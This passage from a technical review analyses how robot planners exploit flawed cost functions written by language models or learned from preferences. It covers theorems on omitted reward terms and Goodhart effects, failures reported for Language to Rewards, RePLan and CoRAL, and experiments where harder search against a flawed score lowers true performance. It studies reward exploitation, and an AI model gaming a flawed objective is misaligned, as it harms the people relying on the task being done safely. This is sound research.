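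Bhamidipaty and colleagues also prove a counterpart to the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues. If the robot can choose among all behaviours, two dynamics models avoid reversals only if they rank every behaviour identically or one of them makes every behaviour equally good. For finite sets of behaviours, the results for rewards and simulators differ. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a condition missing from the earlier guarantee that a safe simplified reward exists, then give a case that meets this condition but has no corresponding safe simulator error.

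Small reversals may not matter, so they ask how far ahead a planner can look before a large one becomes possible. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, and let $\varepsilon$ be the size of reversal that a designer will tolerate. No larger reversal can occur if the effective horizon is at most

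$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. But physics simulators usually predict a single next state. If one puts the hand at 40.0 cm when it is really at 40.1 cm, it has assigned all its probability to the wrong state, so $\delta = 1$. The formula then gives two steps, however small the position error is, so it is little help in judging whether a good simulator is accurate enough.

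### How bad an omission can get

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study how much harm results when a stated reward omits something that matters to a person. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes that the person values, and more of each is always better. A constraint limits how much of all the attributes the world can have at once, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot's reward includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that reward for as long as it can.

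If this process converges, every attribute omitted from the cost ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed capacity to raise an attribute that the cost includes.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a robot's promptness, accuracy, gentleness and clearance from obstacles are numbers whose squares can add up to at most 100, and the person values their sum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same formulas for a system that recommends content. The robot starts with promptness and accuracy at 3 and the other two at 5, for a total of 16. The stated reward includes only promptness and accuracy. If the robot uses up the spare capacity first, it raises both to 5 and the total rises to 20. After that, it can increase the stated reward only by reducing gentleness and clearance. When those two reach zero, promptness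 and accuracy are about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

The floor greatly affects the total, which would end at 19.7 if gentleness and clearance could not fall below 4. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell covers the case with no such floor. Loosely, it assumes that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, fully optimizing an incomplete reward pushes value below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

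Robot planners meet these assumptions only in part. Some goals do trade off against each other, as the theorem requires. Moving faster means moving less gently, and taking a short path can mean hitting a cup that stands in it. But a glass at the far end of the table involves no trade-off, so the robot has no reason to touch it. Motor limits also restrict how rough the robot can be. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that more is always better, whereas many robot costs have a target. The drawer cost is zero once the palm is on the handle and the drawer is fully open, so sacrificing something else would then gain nothing. The pressure to do so is strongest before the robot reaches the target, because each step until then adds to the cost. A planner with a few hundred samples and a short horizon also does not optimize completely. The theorem explains why a missing term can do serious damage,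 but an actual robot may stop well short of the extreme that the theorem describes.

It also points to remedies. If the robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in the stated reward would be a real gain, but someone would have to know what had been omitted. Alternatively, a person can keep revising the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. The guarantee for that method assumes that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, so it doesn't cover a glass that falls before the person can type a warning.

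A term in the wrong place can also do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward function that gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to the goal, as a term for touching the handle might. Suppose reaching the goal gives 100, after which the robot must wait 1,000 steps before it can try again, while the intermediate state gives 5 per step. The robot averages 5 per step by staying in the intermediate state and about 0.1 by going for the goal, so a robot that maximizes its long-run average never finishes the job. A planner that looked only ten steps ahead would miss the long wait and might well go for the goal, so a short horizon would help here, although it caused the fall in the standing example.

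### How much a planner can lose at a given search strength

The theorem on omitted attributes assumes unlimited search, but engineers choose how hard a planner searches. Bakshi and Bose (2026) relate that choice to the possible loss in *Goodhart in the Planner*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimize it. They mainly study scores that a neural network learns from human preferences, and test such scores in simulation, but their central results do not depend on where the score came from.

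Take one moment at which an MPPI planner has drawn $N$ candidate plans, its proposals. Plan $i$ has a scored return $\hat J_i$ and a true return $J_i$, both in the same units. The error is $e_i = \hat J_i - J_i$. Without search, every plan would get the same weight, $1/N$. The planner instead gives plan $i$ the weight $p_i$, and $w_i = N p_i$ is the factor by which it has raised or lowered that plan's share. Three more quantities follow:

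- The scored gain $\hat\Delta$ is the weighted average of the scored returns minus their plain average. The true gain $\Delta$ is the same thing for the true returns.
- The error spread $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the $N$ plans.
- The distance moved, $s$, measures how far the weights are from equal:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_i - 1)^2}$$

Lemma 1 of the paper then reads

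$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sigma_e\, s$$

The true gain differs from the scored gain by at most the error spread times the distance moved. To prove it, subtract one gain from the other:

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,e_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar e)$$

Here $\bar e$ is the average error. Subtracting it changes nothing because the terms $w_i - 1$ add up to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, which in this case are $s$ and $\sigma_e$. The bound is exact when the score overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight that the planner gives it. (Bakshi and Bose disclose that they used an AI system for the derivations. This one is short enough for a reader to check by hand.)

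An error that is the same for every plan has no spread and does no harm. A planner that does not search has distance $s = 0$, so its choice of plan adds no loss. A planner that shares its weight equally among the best $k$ of $N$ plans has $s = \sqrt{N/k - 1}$.

Suppose there are 256 plans whose scores follow a bell curve with a spread of 1, and the error spread is 0.3. The guaranteed gain is the scored gain minus the largest possible error.

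| Plans sharing the weight | Distance moved | Scored gain | Possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 64 | 1.73 | 1.27 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Best 32 | 2.65 | 1.65 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Best 8 | 5.57 | 2.25 | 1.67 | 0.58 |
| Best 1 | 15.97 | 3.3 | 4.8 | −1.5 |

Choosing the single best plan, as predictive sampling does, has by far the highest scored gain and the only negative guarantee. The scored gain of 3.3 comes from the usual approximation $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, but the best of 256 draws averages about 2.8, which makes the guarantee even worse. MPPI at a temperature of 1 is much gentler, moving a distance of about 1.3 for a scored gain of about 1.0, which leaves about 0.6 guaranteed.

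More computing power makes hard search less safe by this measure. Corollary 1 guarantees that the top plan's true gain is at least its scored gain minus $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}$, where $N$ is the number of plans and $\sigma$ is the largest error spread the designer allows for. If scores follow a bell curve, the top score rises very slowly as $N$ grows, while the possible error rises roughly with the square root of $N$. At 4,096 plans, the scored gain would be about 4.1 and the possible error 19.2.

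Theorem 1 identifies the best response. If $\sigma$ is at least as large as the spread of the scores themselves, no choice of weights guarantees any gain, and the planner can do no better than not searching. If $\sigma$ is smaller, the weights with the best guarantee are

$$w_i = \max\!\left(0, \frac{\hat J_i - c}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $c$ is a cut-off that makes the weights average 1, and the temperature $\lambda$ satisfies $\lambda s = \sigma$. Plans below the cut-off get nothing, and weight rises in a straight line above it, not exponentially as in ordinary MPPI. In the example, about four plans in five fall below the cut-off and the guaranteed gain is about 0.97.

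### Applying the bound to written code

Lemma 1, Theorem 1 and Corollary 1 use only two lists of numbers, the scored returns and the true ones, so they hold whether the scores come from a neural network, an engineer's formula or Python written by a language model. Two other results in the paper need labels, meaning human judgements about which of two motions is better. Corollary 2 estimates how many labelled pairs are enough to make search safe, assuming a particular statistical model of the labeller and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Part of Corollary 3 describes what happens when the labeller who checks a score shares its errors.

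This bound's worst case is close to a missing cost term, which makes it more realistic than many worst-case errors. For the single best plan, the worst possible error is concentrated almost entirely on that plan. Suppose one of the 256 plans breaks a glass, the person counts that as a loss of 4.8, and the score omits this loss but is otherwise correct. The errors are then 4.8 for that plan and zero for the others, with a spread of 0.3, as in the table. The score looks accurate because it misjudges only one plan in 256, but if that plan scores highest because it takes the direct route through the glass, a planner that picks the top plan loses the full 4.8. If 64 of the plans hit the glass, the error spread is about 2.1, which is more than the spread of the scores, and no weighting can guarantee a gain.

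The shape of the errors matters in other methods too. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse training with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures departure from ordinary behaviour. Williams and colleagues used the same measure to derive MPPI. When extreme errors are rare enough, relaxing the penalty produces real improvement. When they are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies receive arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. This result concerns language models, but it is a reason not to assume that MPPI's built-in penalty will protect against every flaw in a cost.

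Bakshi and Bose's guarantee also has gaps that matter for a robot. It applies to the average value of plans drawn according to the weights, but MPPI combines the plans and executes their weighted average. If half the good plans pass a glass on the left and half on the right, their average may go straight through it. The paper adds a correction for this averaging, but the correction assumes that the true return changes smoothly with the plan, which isn't the case when a glass either breaks or doesn't. The guarantee also covers only one planning decision, while a planner that replans 40 times a second makes 400 in ten seconds, each with its own error spread. It doesn't cover events beyond the planning horizon.

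Bakshi and Bose prove that searching harder keeps raising the average true return of the weighted plans as long as scored and true returns remain positively correlated among the plans the planner currently favours. A flawed cost can meet this condition, and harder search then helps even though the bound allows a loss.

None of these theorems estimates how often a language model writes a cost with a harmful error. Applying the bound to a particular cost requires knowing the spread of its error over the plans the robot is considering at that moment. Nobody can get that number from the code alone, because it depends on what the code leaves out and how many of the plans the omission would affect. Corollary 2 shows that the error shrinks as people label more pairs, but this only helps with scores learned from labels, since a cost written from a single prompt has no sample size to increase.

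## Failures reported by the builders of these systems

The theorems do not establish how often a language model writes a harmful cost. The most direct evidence comes from engineers who built such systems and reported their failures, and three papers give enough detail to trace those failures to their causes. Yu and colleagues tested their drawer-opening system, Language to Rewards, on 17 tasks. *REPLAN* (Skreta, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reused much of that system's prompting and added a model that answers questions about camera images, to determine why a step had failed. *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) let the language model write its own cost terms instead of choosing them from a fixed menu.

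| | Language to Rewards | RePLan | CoRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Simulated four-legged robot, simulated arm and hand, real arm | Franka Panda arm with gripper, simulated and real | Franka Panda arm with gripper, simulated and real |
| Language model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Optimizer | iLQG and predictive sampling | Predictive sampling | MPPI with 256 rollouts of 32 steps |
| Main test | 17 simulated tasks, 10 codes per task, 50 runs per code | 8 simulated tasks, 10 runs each | 6 tasks, 10 trials each, in simulation and again on the real arm |

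Yu and colleagues report that Language to Rewards reliably handled 90 per cent of its tasks, against 50 per cent for a method in which GPT-4 strings together ready-made movements. They tested the full system with ten versions of the code per task and fifty runs per version, or 8,500 runs in all, which helps to separate faulty costs from failed searches. Differences between versions for the same task point to the cost, while differences between runs of the same version point to the search, since the simulation supplied exact positions and the planner used the same physics engine as the test. On most tasks the optimizer succeeded almost every time once the code was right, so faulty code explains most of the failures there. Results varied more on movements that need speed or precision, such as standing on two legs or setting a banana upright.

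In a demonstration from the same paper, GPT-4 wrote a clearly wrong cost. A user had the simulated four-legged robot stand upright and then asked for a moonwalk. The user next had to explain that a moonwalk means walking backward while the feet swing as if they were moving forward, and told GPT-4 to correct its answer. Improving the search would not fix this kind of error, because the optimizer can already follow the wrong target well.

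### Costs that state the goal but give no guidance

When Yu and colleagues removed the Motion Descriptor's form, GPT-4's costs for the drawer and the faucet often left out the palm. One published sample for "Turn on the faucet" has a single term, which adds 10 at every step while the faucet is shut. As with the drawer, this gives the search almost no guidance.

Such a cost is correctly specified, but the search failed to find the motion that it favoured. The remedy was still to change the cost. The form has a line for the object that the palm should approach, so GPT-4 seldom omits it.

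Cicek and colleagues found a similar weakness when their arm had to flip a box by pushing it against a wall. In the full system, the language model also names a region of the box where the gripper should make contact, and a cost term draws the gripper there. Without this guidance, the simulated gripper wandered, taking 199 control steps instead of 32 and travelling 3.69 m instead of 1.33 m. The planning cost stayed high and erratic throughout. This again suggests that the search failed, because an optimizer that exploits a flawed cost reaches a low score. A gripper that travels almost three times as far also has more chances to hit something, so a failed search can do as much damage as exploitation.

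### Motions too fast for a real arm

Yu and colleagues write that their optimizer discovered highly dynamic and dexterous manoeuvres in simulation, but that current hardware cannot perform them. They present this as a sign of the optimizer's capability. On that reading, the search found good solutions that the real machine was too weak to carry out, and the fault lies in a dynamics model that allowed movements no real arm could make.

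But the published costs for the arm and hand also contain nothing about speed. On the project page, the code for "flip the bowl" has two terms, one for the distance from palm to bowl and one for turning the bowl by 180 degrees. The code for turning on a faucet and setting a box upright is just as simple. With such a cost, the fastest motion the simulator permits will often have the lowest cost, as with the hand and the apple, and any competent search would find it.

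The two explanations call for different fixes. If the simulated motors were too strong, lowering their limits would produce plans the real arm could follow, but the optimizer would still move the arm as fast as the new limits allowed. Yu and colleagues changed the cost instead and said one reason was to prevent jerky motion, which suggests that the movements were unwanted as well as impossible. They report no measured speeds, so how much each cause contributed is unknown.

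Their addition for the real arm has five parts:

| What the part penalizes | When it applies | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the hand | Above 0.3 m/s | 3 |
| Speed of the joints, taken together | Above 0.7 rad/s | 1 |
| Speed of the object | Always | 0.05 |
| Difference in speed between hand and object | When the two are close | 0.1 |
| A gripper that is closed away from objects or open near them | Always | 0.4 |

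The first two parts are meant to keep the arm slow. The next two discourage it from tossing or spinning what it holds, and the last makes the grasp cleaner. None of the five measures force or jerk, and a short lunge can still be the best plan when only speed is penalized. The formula also includes only one object's speed, so it apparently would not cover a glass nearby.

Whether the term is strong enough depends on the rest of the cost. Suppose the drawer formula from the simulated hand is applied with the handle 0.3 m away, a drawer that slides 0.3 m, and steps of 0.1 s scored over two seconds. At 0.3 m/s the motion incurs no speed penalty and has a cost of 129.8. At 1 m/s the cost is 35.8 before the penalty. Squaring the first part of the term, as the paper does with its other terms, adds $(3 \times 1)^2 = 9$ for each of six steps, which brings the total to 89.8. Counting hand speed alone,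 the optimizer would still select the faster motion, at more than three times the threshold. This shows that a safety term tuned on one task can be too weak for another, but it does not predict what the arm used by Yu and colleagues would do, because they used the term for pushing and grasping, not for drawers.

Skreta and colleagues report a similar problem. MPC often generated actions that would not be deemed safe in a laboratory, so they added terms to the cost to comply with safety constraints. This two-sentence passage is the closest any of the three papers comes to reporting dangerous behaviour. It gives no count and describes neither the actions nor the added terms. The unsafe actions may have occurred only in simulation, because the team planned there and sent a trajectory to the arm only if the simulation succeeded. The cost is the most likely source of the problem, since the team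 responded by adding terms to it, but a simulator that permitted unrealistic motion could have contributed.

In both systems, the engineers had to add safeguards by hand, and the prompts gave the language model little reason to add any. Skreta and colleagues kept the rules that the robot can do anything and that the code need not cover extras such as stopping. The four-legged robot's prompt describes a low-level controller that will maintain balance, but the system's only controller is the optimizer, which balances the robot only if falling raises the cost. In the published code for standing upright, falling does raise the cost, since the height and pitch terms add about 1.8 per step when the robot lies flat with its torso at 0.1 m. This penalty comes from the pose GPT-4 requested, and it helps prevent a fall only if the fall would occur within the optimizer's planning horizon.

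RePLan also has a filter, the Verifier, that could delete terms meant to prevent damage. The Verifier is a second call to the language model that compares each generated term with the steps of the motion plan and deletes any term that matches none. It is useful for removing irrelevant terms, and the average completion rate fell from 86 to about 67 per cent when Skreta and colleagues ran RePLan without it. But if GPT-4 had added a term to protect a glass, the Verifier would probably have deleted it, because protecting the glass is not a step in opening a cabinet.

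### Weights that a language model has to choose

A fixed menu with default weights prevents many errors of balance. CoRAL gives up that protection, and Cicek and colleagues report that GPT-4o occasionally wrote costs with weights as uneven as 1000 to 1. The weights in their example belong to two terms:

$$w_d\,\lVert \mathbf{p}_{\text{target}} - \mathbf{p}_{\text{obj}} \rVert^2 + w_c\,\mathbb{I}\{\text{no contact}\}$$

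The first term grows with the object's distance from its target, and the second adds $w_c$ whenever the gripper is not touching the object. Suppose $w_d = 1000$, $w_c = 1$ and the object is 20 cm from its target. Moving it 1 cm closer lowers the cost by 3.9 per step, while losing contact raises it by only 1. A plan that strikes the object and lets it slide can then have a lower total cost than one that pushes it steadily. Cicek and colleagues say that MPPI in effect ignored some of the objectives, but they do not describe the resulting motion.

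They responded by telling GPT-4o to justify the relative importance of each term and to keep the weights within comparable ranges, typically from 0.1 to 10. This rules out the extreme cases but does not guarantee balance, because the terms have different units. With both weights at 1, an object 20 cm from its target adds 0.04 to the cost at each step and lost contact adds 1, so keeping contact lowers the total far more than moving the object does. Even if the distance term is weighted 1000 times as heavily as the contact term, the two are about equal when the object is 3 cm away.

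A language model that chooses the weights can also change the search strength by accident. In the earlier example of MPPI, the best of three rollouts received 72 per cent of the blend. If the model had written every weight ten times as large, that rollout would take practically everything. Cicek and colleagues therefore reset the temperature at every planning cycle, using the effective sample size

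$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} W_i^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the share of rollout $i$. This number is 1 if one rollout takes everything and $K$ if all share equally. They choose the temperature that brings it to about a fifth of the 256 rollouts, or 51. Multiplying the whole cost by ten then changes nothing, though an imbalance between terms remains.

The paper prints one complete cost by the language model, for pushing a cutting board to the edge of a table and picking it up. It is far more elaborate than the drawer code, with terms for contact, drift, rotation, alignment and lifting. Some of its terms do less than a reader might assume:

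- The penalty on effort has a weight of 0.001. An action of size 1 adds 0.001 to the cost, while bringing the gripper 1 cm closer to its picking point can take off 0.2, so large movements are almost free.
- The penalty on elapsed time is the same for every rollout at a given step. Only differences in cost affect MPPI, so this term has no effect.
- The penalty on lost contact relies on a signal from the simulator. If the signal is missing, the code assumes that the gripper is in contact, and the penalty disappears without an error message.
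- The reward for lifting has no target height, so higher is always better. A separate score, which falls when the board moves fast, makes a violent fling less attractive.

The cost has no term for force, joint limits or collisions with other objects, although the prompt calls for force terms where relevant. Cicek and colleagues do not say that this cost produced rough motion. The example shows that a reviewer cannot judge a cost by the labels on its terms.

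### Errors about when a step is finished

Tasks with several steps need a rule for moving from one step to the next. A gripper cannot get its fingers under a cutting board that lies flat on a table, so the arm first has to push the board until the handle hangs over the edge. Cicek and colleagues give an example of a faulty rule that starts the picking step once the board's edge has passed the table's edge by a small margin. If the margin is too small, or the measured edge isn't the one with the handle, the gripper reaches for a handle it cannot yet grasp. A better rule would start the picking step only once the handle itself hangs far enough over the edge and the board has stopped sliding.

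The printed cost blends the two steps gradually, using a score for how ready the board is. As the score rises, the penalties for drift and lost contact shrink, so an optimizer could in principle lower the cost by raising the score early. That would be exploitation in the strict sense. The reported errors are simpler, because the optimizer followed a rule that was itself wrong.

Cicek and colleagues say that such errors occurred in fewer than 10 per cent of trials and did more harm than small errors in the weights. They do not say which trials they counted. The figure means at most five errors if they counted all 60 simulated trials of the full system, or at most one if they counted only the 20 trials of the two tasks named as examples.

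The equivalent in RePLan is a label that marks one cost term as the primary reward, which determines when the robot stops. In one run, a bar held a cabinet shut. GPT-4 correctly wrote one term to bring the palm to the bar and another to move the bar away, but it labelled the first as primary. The optimizer therefore stopped as soon as the palm reached the bar, without moving it. The two terms would have favoured removing the bar if the optimizer had kept running, so this was a mistake in the generated code, not exploitation of the formula.

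### Failures that a better cost would not fix

Cicek and colleagues came closest to sorting failures by experiment. They repeated the cutting-board task in simulation while replacing the system's estimates with true values:

| Information given to the planner | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Estimated positions and physics, no correction of the physics | 2 |
| Estimated positions, physics corrected during the task | 5 |
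| Estimated positions, true mass and friction | 5 |
| True positions, physics corrected during the task | 7 |
| True positions, true mass and friction | 8 |

With only ten trials per row, small differences mean little. Still, the arm failed five times with its ordinary estimates and only twice with perfect information, so misjudged positions and physics probably caused more of the failures than the cost did. The vision system was usually accurate to within 5 mm, but it sometimes lost track of the board when the gripper covered it, which raised its average error to 13 mm.

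Errors in the physics model can also make a robot handle objects too roughly. In one test, the team set the mass of a 0.25 kg board to 2 kg in the planner. This error makes a planner push harder than necessary, even if its cost function is perfect. The language model corrected the estimate over several rounds by comparing the board's actual behavior with the simulator's predictions.

Most of the other failures in RePLan came from misreading the scene. In one run, a kettle blocked the microwave door. Three of five answers from the vision model identified the kettle, but GPT-4 summarized them as a problem with the cabinet door, so the robot went to the cabinet and never moved the kettle. In another run, GPT-4 asked the vision model which cube had "the same colour" without specifying what to compare it to, and the robot moved the wrong cube. In both runs the robot pursued the wrong subtask,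 so a better-weighted cost for that subtask would not have helped.

The search also failed occasionally. Skreta and colleagues ran four single movements 20 times each under ideal conditions. The optimizer opened a door, removed a bar and pulled a lever every time, but moved the kettle in only 80 per cent of runs. In the full tasks it did worst with the barred cabinet, succeeding 60 per cent of the time. Skreta and colleagues suspect that the robot sometimes pushed the bar or block to a spot where it could no longer retrieve it. That would also fit a short horizon, since the optimizer does not account for dead ends beyond it.

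### Flawed costs written by engineers

Cicek and colleagues also had a human expert write costs for the same arm and tasks. The expert wrote two versions, one with a single cost for the whole task and one with a separate cost for each stage, and tuned both in a separate environment before the test. The table also includes the team's own version of the Language to Rewards method.

| Successes out of 10 | Language to Rewards | Expert, single cost | Expert, staged costs | CoRAL, simulated | CoRAL, real arm |
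|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push and pick up a cutting board | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Pick up a box | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pick and place in clutter | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Push with constant force | 5 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Flip a box | 4 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Flip a box against a wall | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

The expert's single cost failed every time with the cutting board and seven times out of ten with the wall, so a human expert can also write a cost that fails to guide a robot through a task in stages. With staged costs, the expert succeeded in 57 of 60 trials, compared with 50 for CoRAL.

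Letting the language model write new cost terms did not help much by itself. When Cicek and colleagues switched off the part of CoRAL that revises the cost and the physics after a failure, it succeeded in only 25 of 60 simulated trials, despite its extra guidance about contact. Language to Rewards, which uses a fixed menu of cost terms, succeeded in 29. The systems differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the cost is written.

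Rival builders also tend to choose tasks on which their own addition matters. In the tests by Skreta and colleagues, Language to Rewards completed 21 per cent of runs, but many of the tests included a hidden obstacle that the method could not detect without a camera. The tests are a fair measure of what a camera adds, but their failure rate is a poor estimate of how often GPT-4 writes a bad cost.

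*Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes a failure outside the laboratory that involved no language model. An off-road vehicle was following a planned path closely when its MPPI planner began to cut inside the path. After about two seconds, a person had to take over because the vehicle was nearing dense vegetation. The paper attributes the failure to a path-following weight that was too low and to sampling too sparse to include a plan close enough to the path. It rules out the dynamics model, which had been tracking the path accurately. The builders had chosen the weight themselves, and the error appeared only when the vehicle reached a place where the cost function favored cutting the corner.

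### Systems that divide the work differently

In *NARRATE* (Ismail, Arbues and colleagues, 2024), the language model writes constraints as well as objectives for an MPC controller, and the system was run on two kinds of real robot. A hard constraint removes the need to choose a large enough penalty, but the language model still has to supply the constraint. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) builds on that system but learns the objectives and constraints from human demonstrations, so a mistake would come from the demonstrations or from matching a new instruction to them.

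In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the language model retunes an MPPI cost with terms for path tracking, speed and collision risk. Engineers therefore included the most important safety term in advance, and the user approves each change before it takes effect. *VLM-MPPI* (2026), which flies a drone indoors, restricts the model further. Google's Gemini 2.5 only selects one of several flight modes, each with a cost that engineers wrote, so it can choose the wrong mode but cannot omit a cost term.

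The three main systems used GPT-4 or GPT-4o to write their costs. Even CoRAL, published in May 2026, used a model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. A newer model would probably interpret "moonwalk" correctly and might set more sensible weights, but a fixed menu would restrict it just as much.

### Rough motions that count as successes

An optimizer that exploits a cost often finishes the task, which counts as a success in these tests. Yu and colleagues check only whether the goal was met. Cicek and colleagues use a yes-or-no measure over ten trials. RePLan records whether the robot completed the task and automatically checks whether the primary term reached its target. The failures these papers describe are therefore mostly cases in which the robot got stuck, stopped early or did the wrong thing, and would not include runs in which it completed the task violently.

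CoRAL's revision step can miss the same kind of flaw. It starts only after repeated failures, and the prompt for rewriting the cost includes the object's position and the resulting cost over the last five steps, but no forces. If a cost led the robot to finish the job by slamming the board against the table, CoRAL would not revise it and would store it in memory as a good example for later tasks.

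Measurements of the motion itself are rare. Cicek and colleagues plot the force during one real trial of the constant-force task, in which the gripper held the force near the intended 5 newtons. This is good evidence of control in a task whose instructions specified the force. They report no forces for the five other tasks, and none of the three papers counts joint-limit violations or reports jerk. Bhardwaj and colleagues counted limit violations for their hand-written cost function in 2021, so the measurement is practical. A simulator already calculates contact forces and joint positions at every step, so the builders could save them with almost no extra work.

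None of the three papers reports an injury or a damaged robot. However, the physical arms worked in laboratories on a few tasks, and two of the teams had already added cost terms to restrain the arms. The lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence of how a robot would behave in a kitchen with a cost that nobody had corrected.

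## Experiments in which a planner searches against a flawed score

The builders of language-model systems did not report how their results changed with search strength, so the failures of those systems don't show whether a harder search would have helped or hurt. In the experiments that accompany their theorems, Bakshi and Bose gave an MPPI planner a flawed score and varied how strongly it favoured the best-scoring plans. The scores came from small neural networks trained on preference labels, not from code written by a language model.

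### How the experiments isolate the score

The five main tasks are simulated. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and Hopper is a one-legged jumper. In the other three tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window.

For each task, Bakshi and Bose trained a policy to imitate recorded behaviour. At every step, the planner took this cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps, made 256 noisy versions of it, scored them and executed the first action of their weighted average. It predicted the results with the same MuJoCo simulation that the robot moved in, so the dynamics model was exact. They also ran the planner with the true reward as its score, which they call a perfect scorer. If the planner does badly even with this scorer, something other than the score is causing the failure.

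Each learned scorer trained on pairs of short clips with labels for the better one. It assumes that the labeller prefers clip A to clip B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the clips' total learned rewards. For the two walkers, crowd workers had labelled 2,000 pairs each, agreeing with the true ranking on 73 per cent of HalfCheetah pairs and 64 per cent of Hopper pairs. For the arm, a program generated synthetic labels that were right 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred drawer and plate pairs by eye, with the two clips in random order. On the drawer pairs that they felt able to decide, they were right about 98 per cent of the time.

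### What harder search did

In the results below, gentle search uses a temperature of 3 and hard search uses a temperature of 0.01. "No search" weights all 256 plans equally. The figures are average true returns, so higher is better.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | No search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
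| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 852 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 852 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,051 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

HalfCheetah is the clearest case among the walkers. As the planner searched more, its return fell from 480 to 262 with the flawed scorer but rose from 884 to 980 with the perfect one.

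The drawer results with human labels are the most extreme. The cloned policy opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs, and the weakest search opened it in 20 of 20. The drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs at every temperature of 0.1 or below.

More labels sometimes fixed the problem. With 2,000 synthetic labels on the drawer task, harder search raised the return from 899 to 948. On the plate task, it still cut the return from 977 to 319, lower than with 500 labels. On the window-opening task, harder search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. Hard search against a flawed score can therefore help on one task and do serious harm on a similar one.

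Changing how the planner searched did not remove the effect. Bakshi and Bose tried the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples plans, keeps the best few and samples again around them. It was their strongest optimizer with the perfect scorer, but it never completed the plate task with a learned scorer. They also tried choosing the best of $N$ noisy single actions, a method that some robot systems use with a learned checker. With 500 labelled pairs, choosing among 16 actions gave a return of 530 on the drawer, compared with 755 for taking one noisy action. With 2,000 pairs, choosing helped at every $N$.

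### Why Hopper fell with a perfect scorer

On Hopper, harder search cut the return from 575 to 396 even with the perfect scorer. At temperatures of 1 or below, the robot fell before the episode ended in most runs. The planner scored only the next 20 steps of a 200-step episode, so it could pick a motion that led to a fall just beyond its horizon, as in the standing example.

On Hopper, performance fell by 112 points between gentle and hard search with the learned scorer, and by 179 with the perfect scorer used as a control. Hopper is therefore weak evidence that hard search exploits a flawed score, since much of the loss would have occurred even with a perfect one.

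### How an accurate scorer kept the drawer shut

The most accurate labels led to the worst result, which seems odd. Before testing the scorers in the planner, Bakshi and Bose checked each one on pairs it had not trained on. The scorer that learned from human labels got 97 per cent right, more than any other they trained.

The labeller had called 55 of the 300 drawer pairs too close to decide. When the researchers instead ranked the two attempts in every pair by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and the result was the same when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they kept only the pairs the labeller had decided, still ranked by true return, the drawer never opened. So the scorer needed those close comparisons in particular. A planner compares many small variations on one plan, and a scorer that separates good attempts from bad ones may still rank those variations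 poorly.

The scorer trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels was right on 88 per cent of unseen pairs, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal this weakness because they used different motions from those the planner proposed.

The arm also failed in two different ways, one of which occurred on the drawer task with synthetic labels. It lifted its hand into a part of the workspace that the training data did not cover, and stayed there. This was exploitation in the strict sense, because the scorer gave the behaviour high scores and its estimate for the whole episode rose as the true return fell.

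With human labels, the hand pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. Here the scorer's estimate for the episode *fell* along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose think that the planner kept choosing plans that looked good when it made them but did not hold up once it replanned. They compare this to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking of many noisy estimates to be an overestimate. (They offer both explanations as readings of the data, not as proven mechanisms.)

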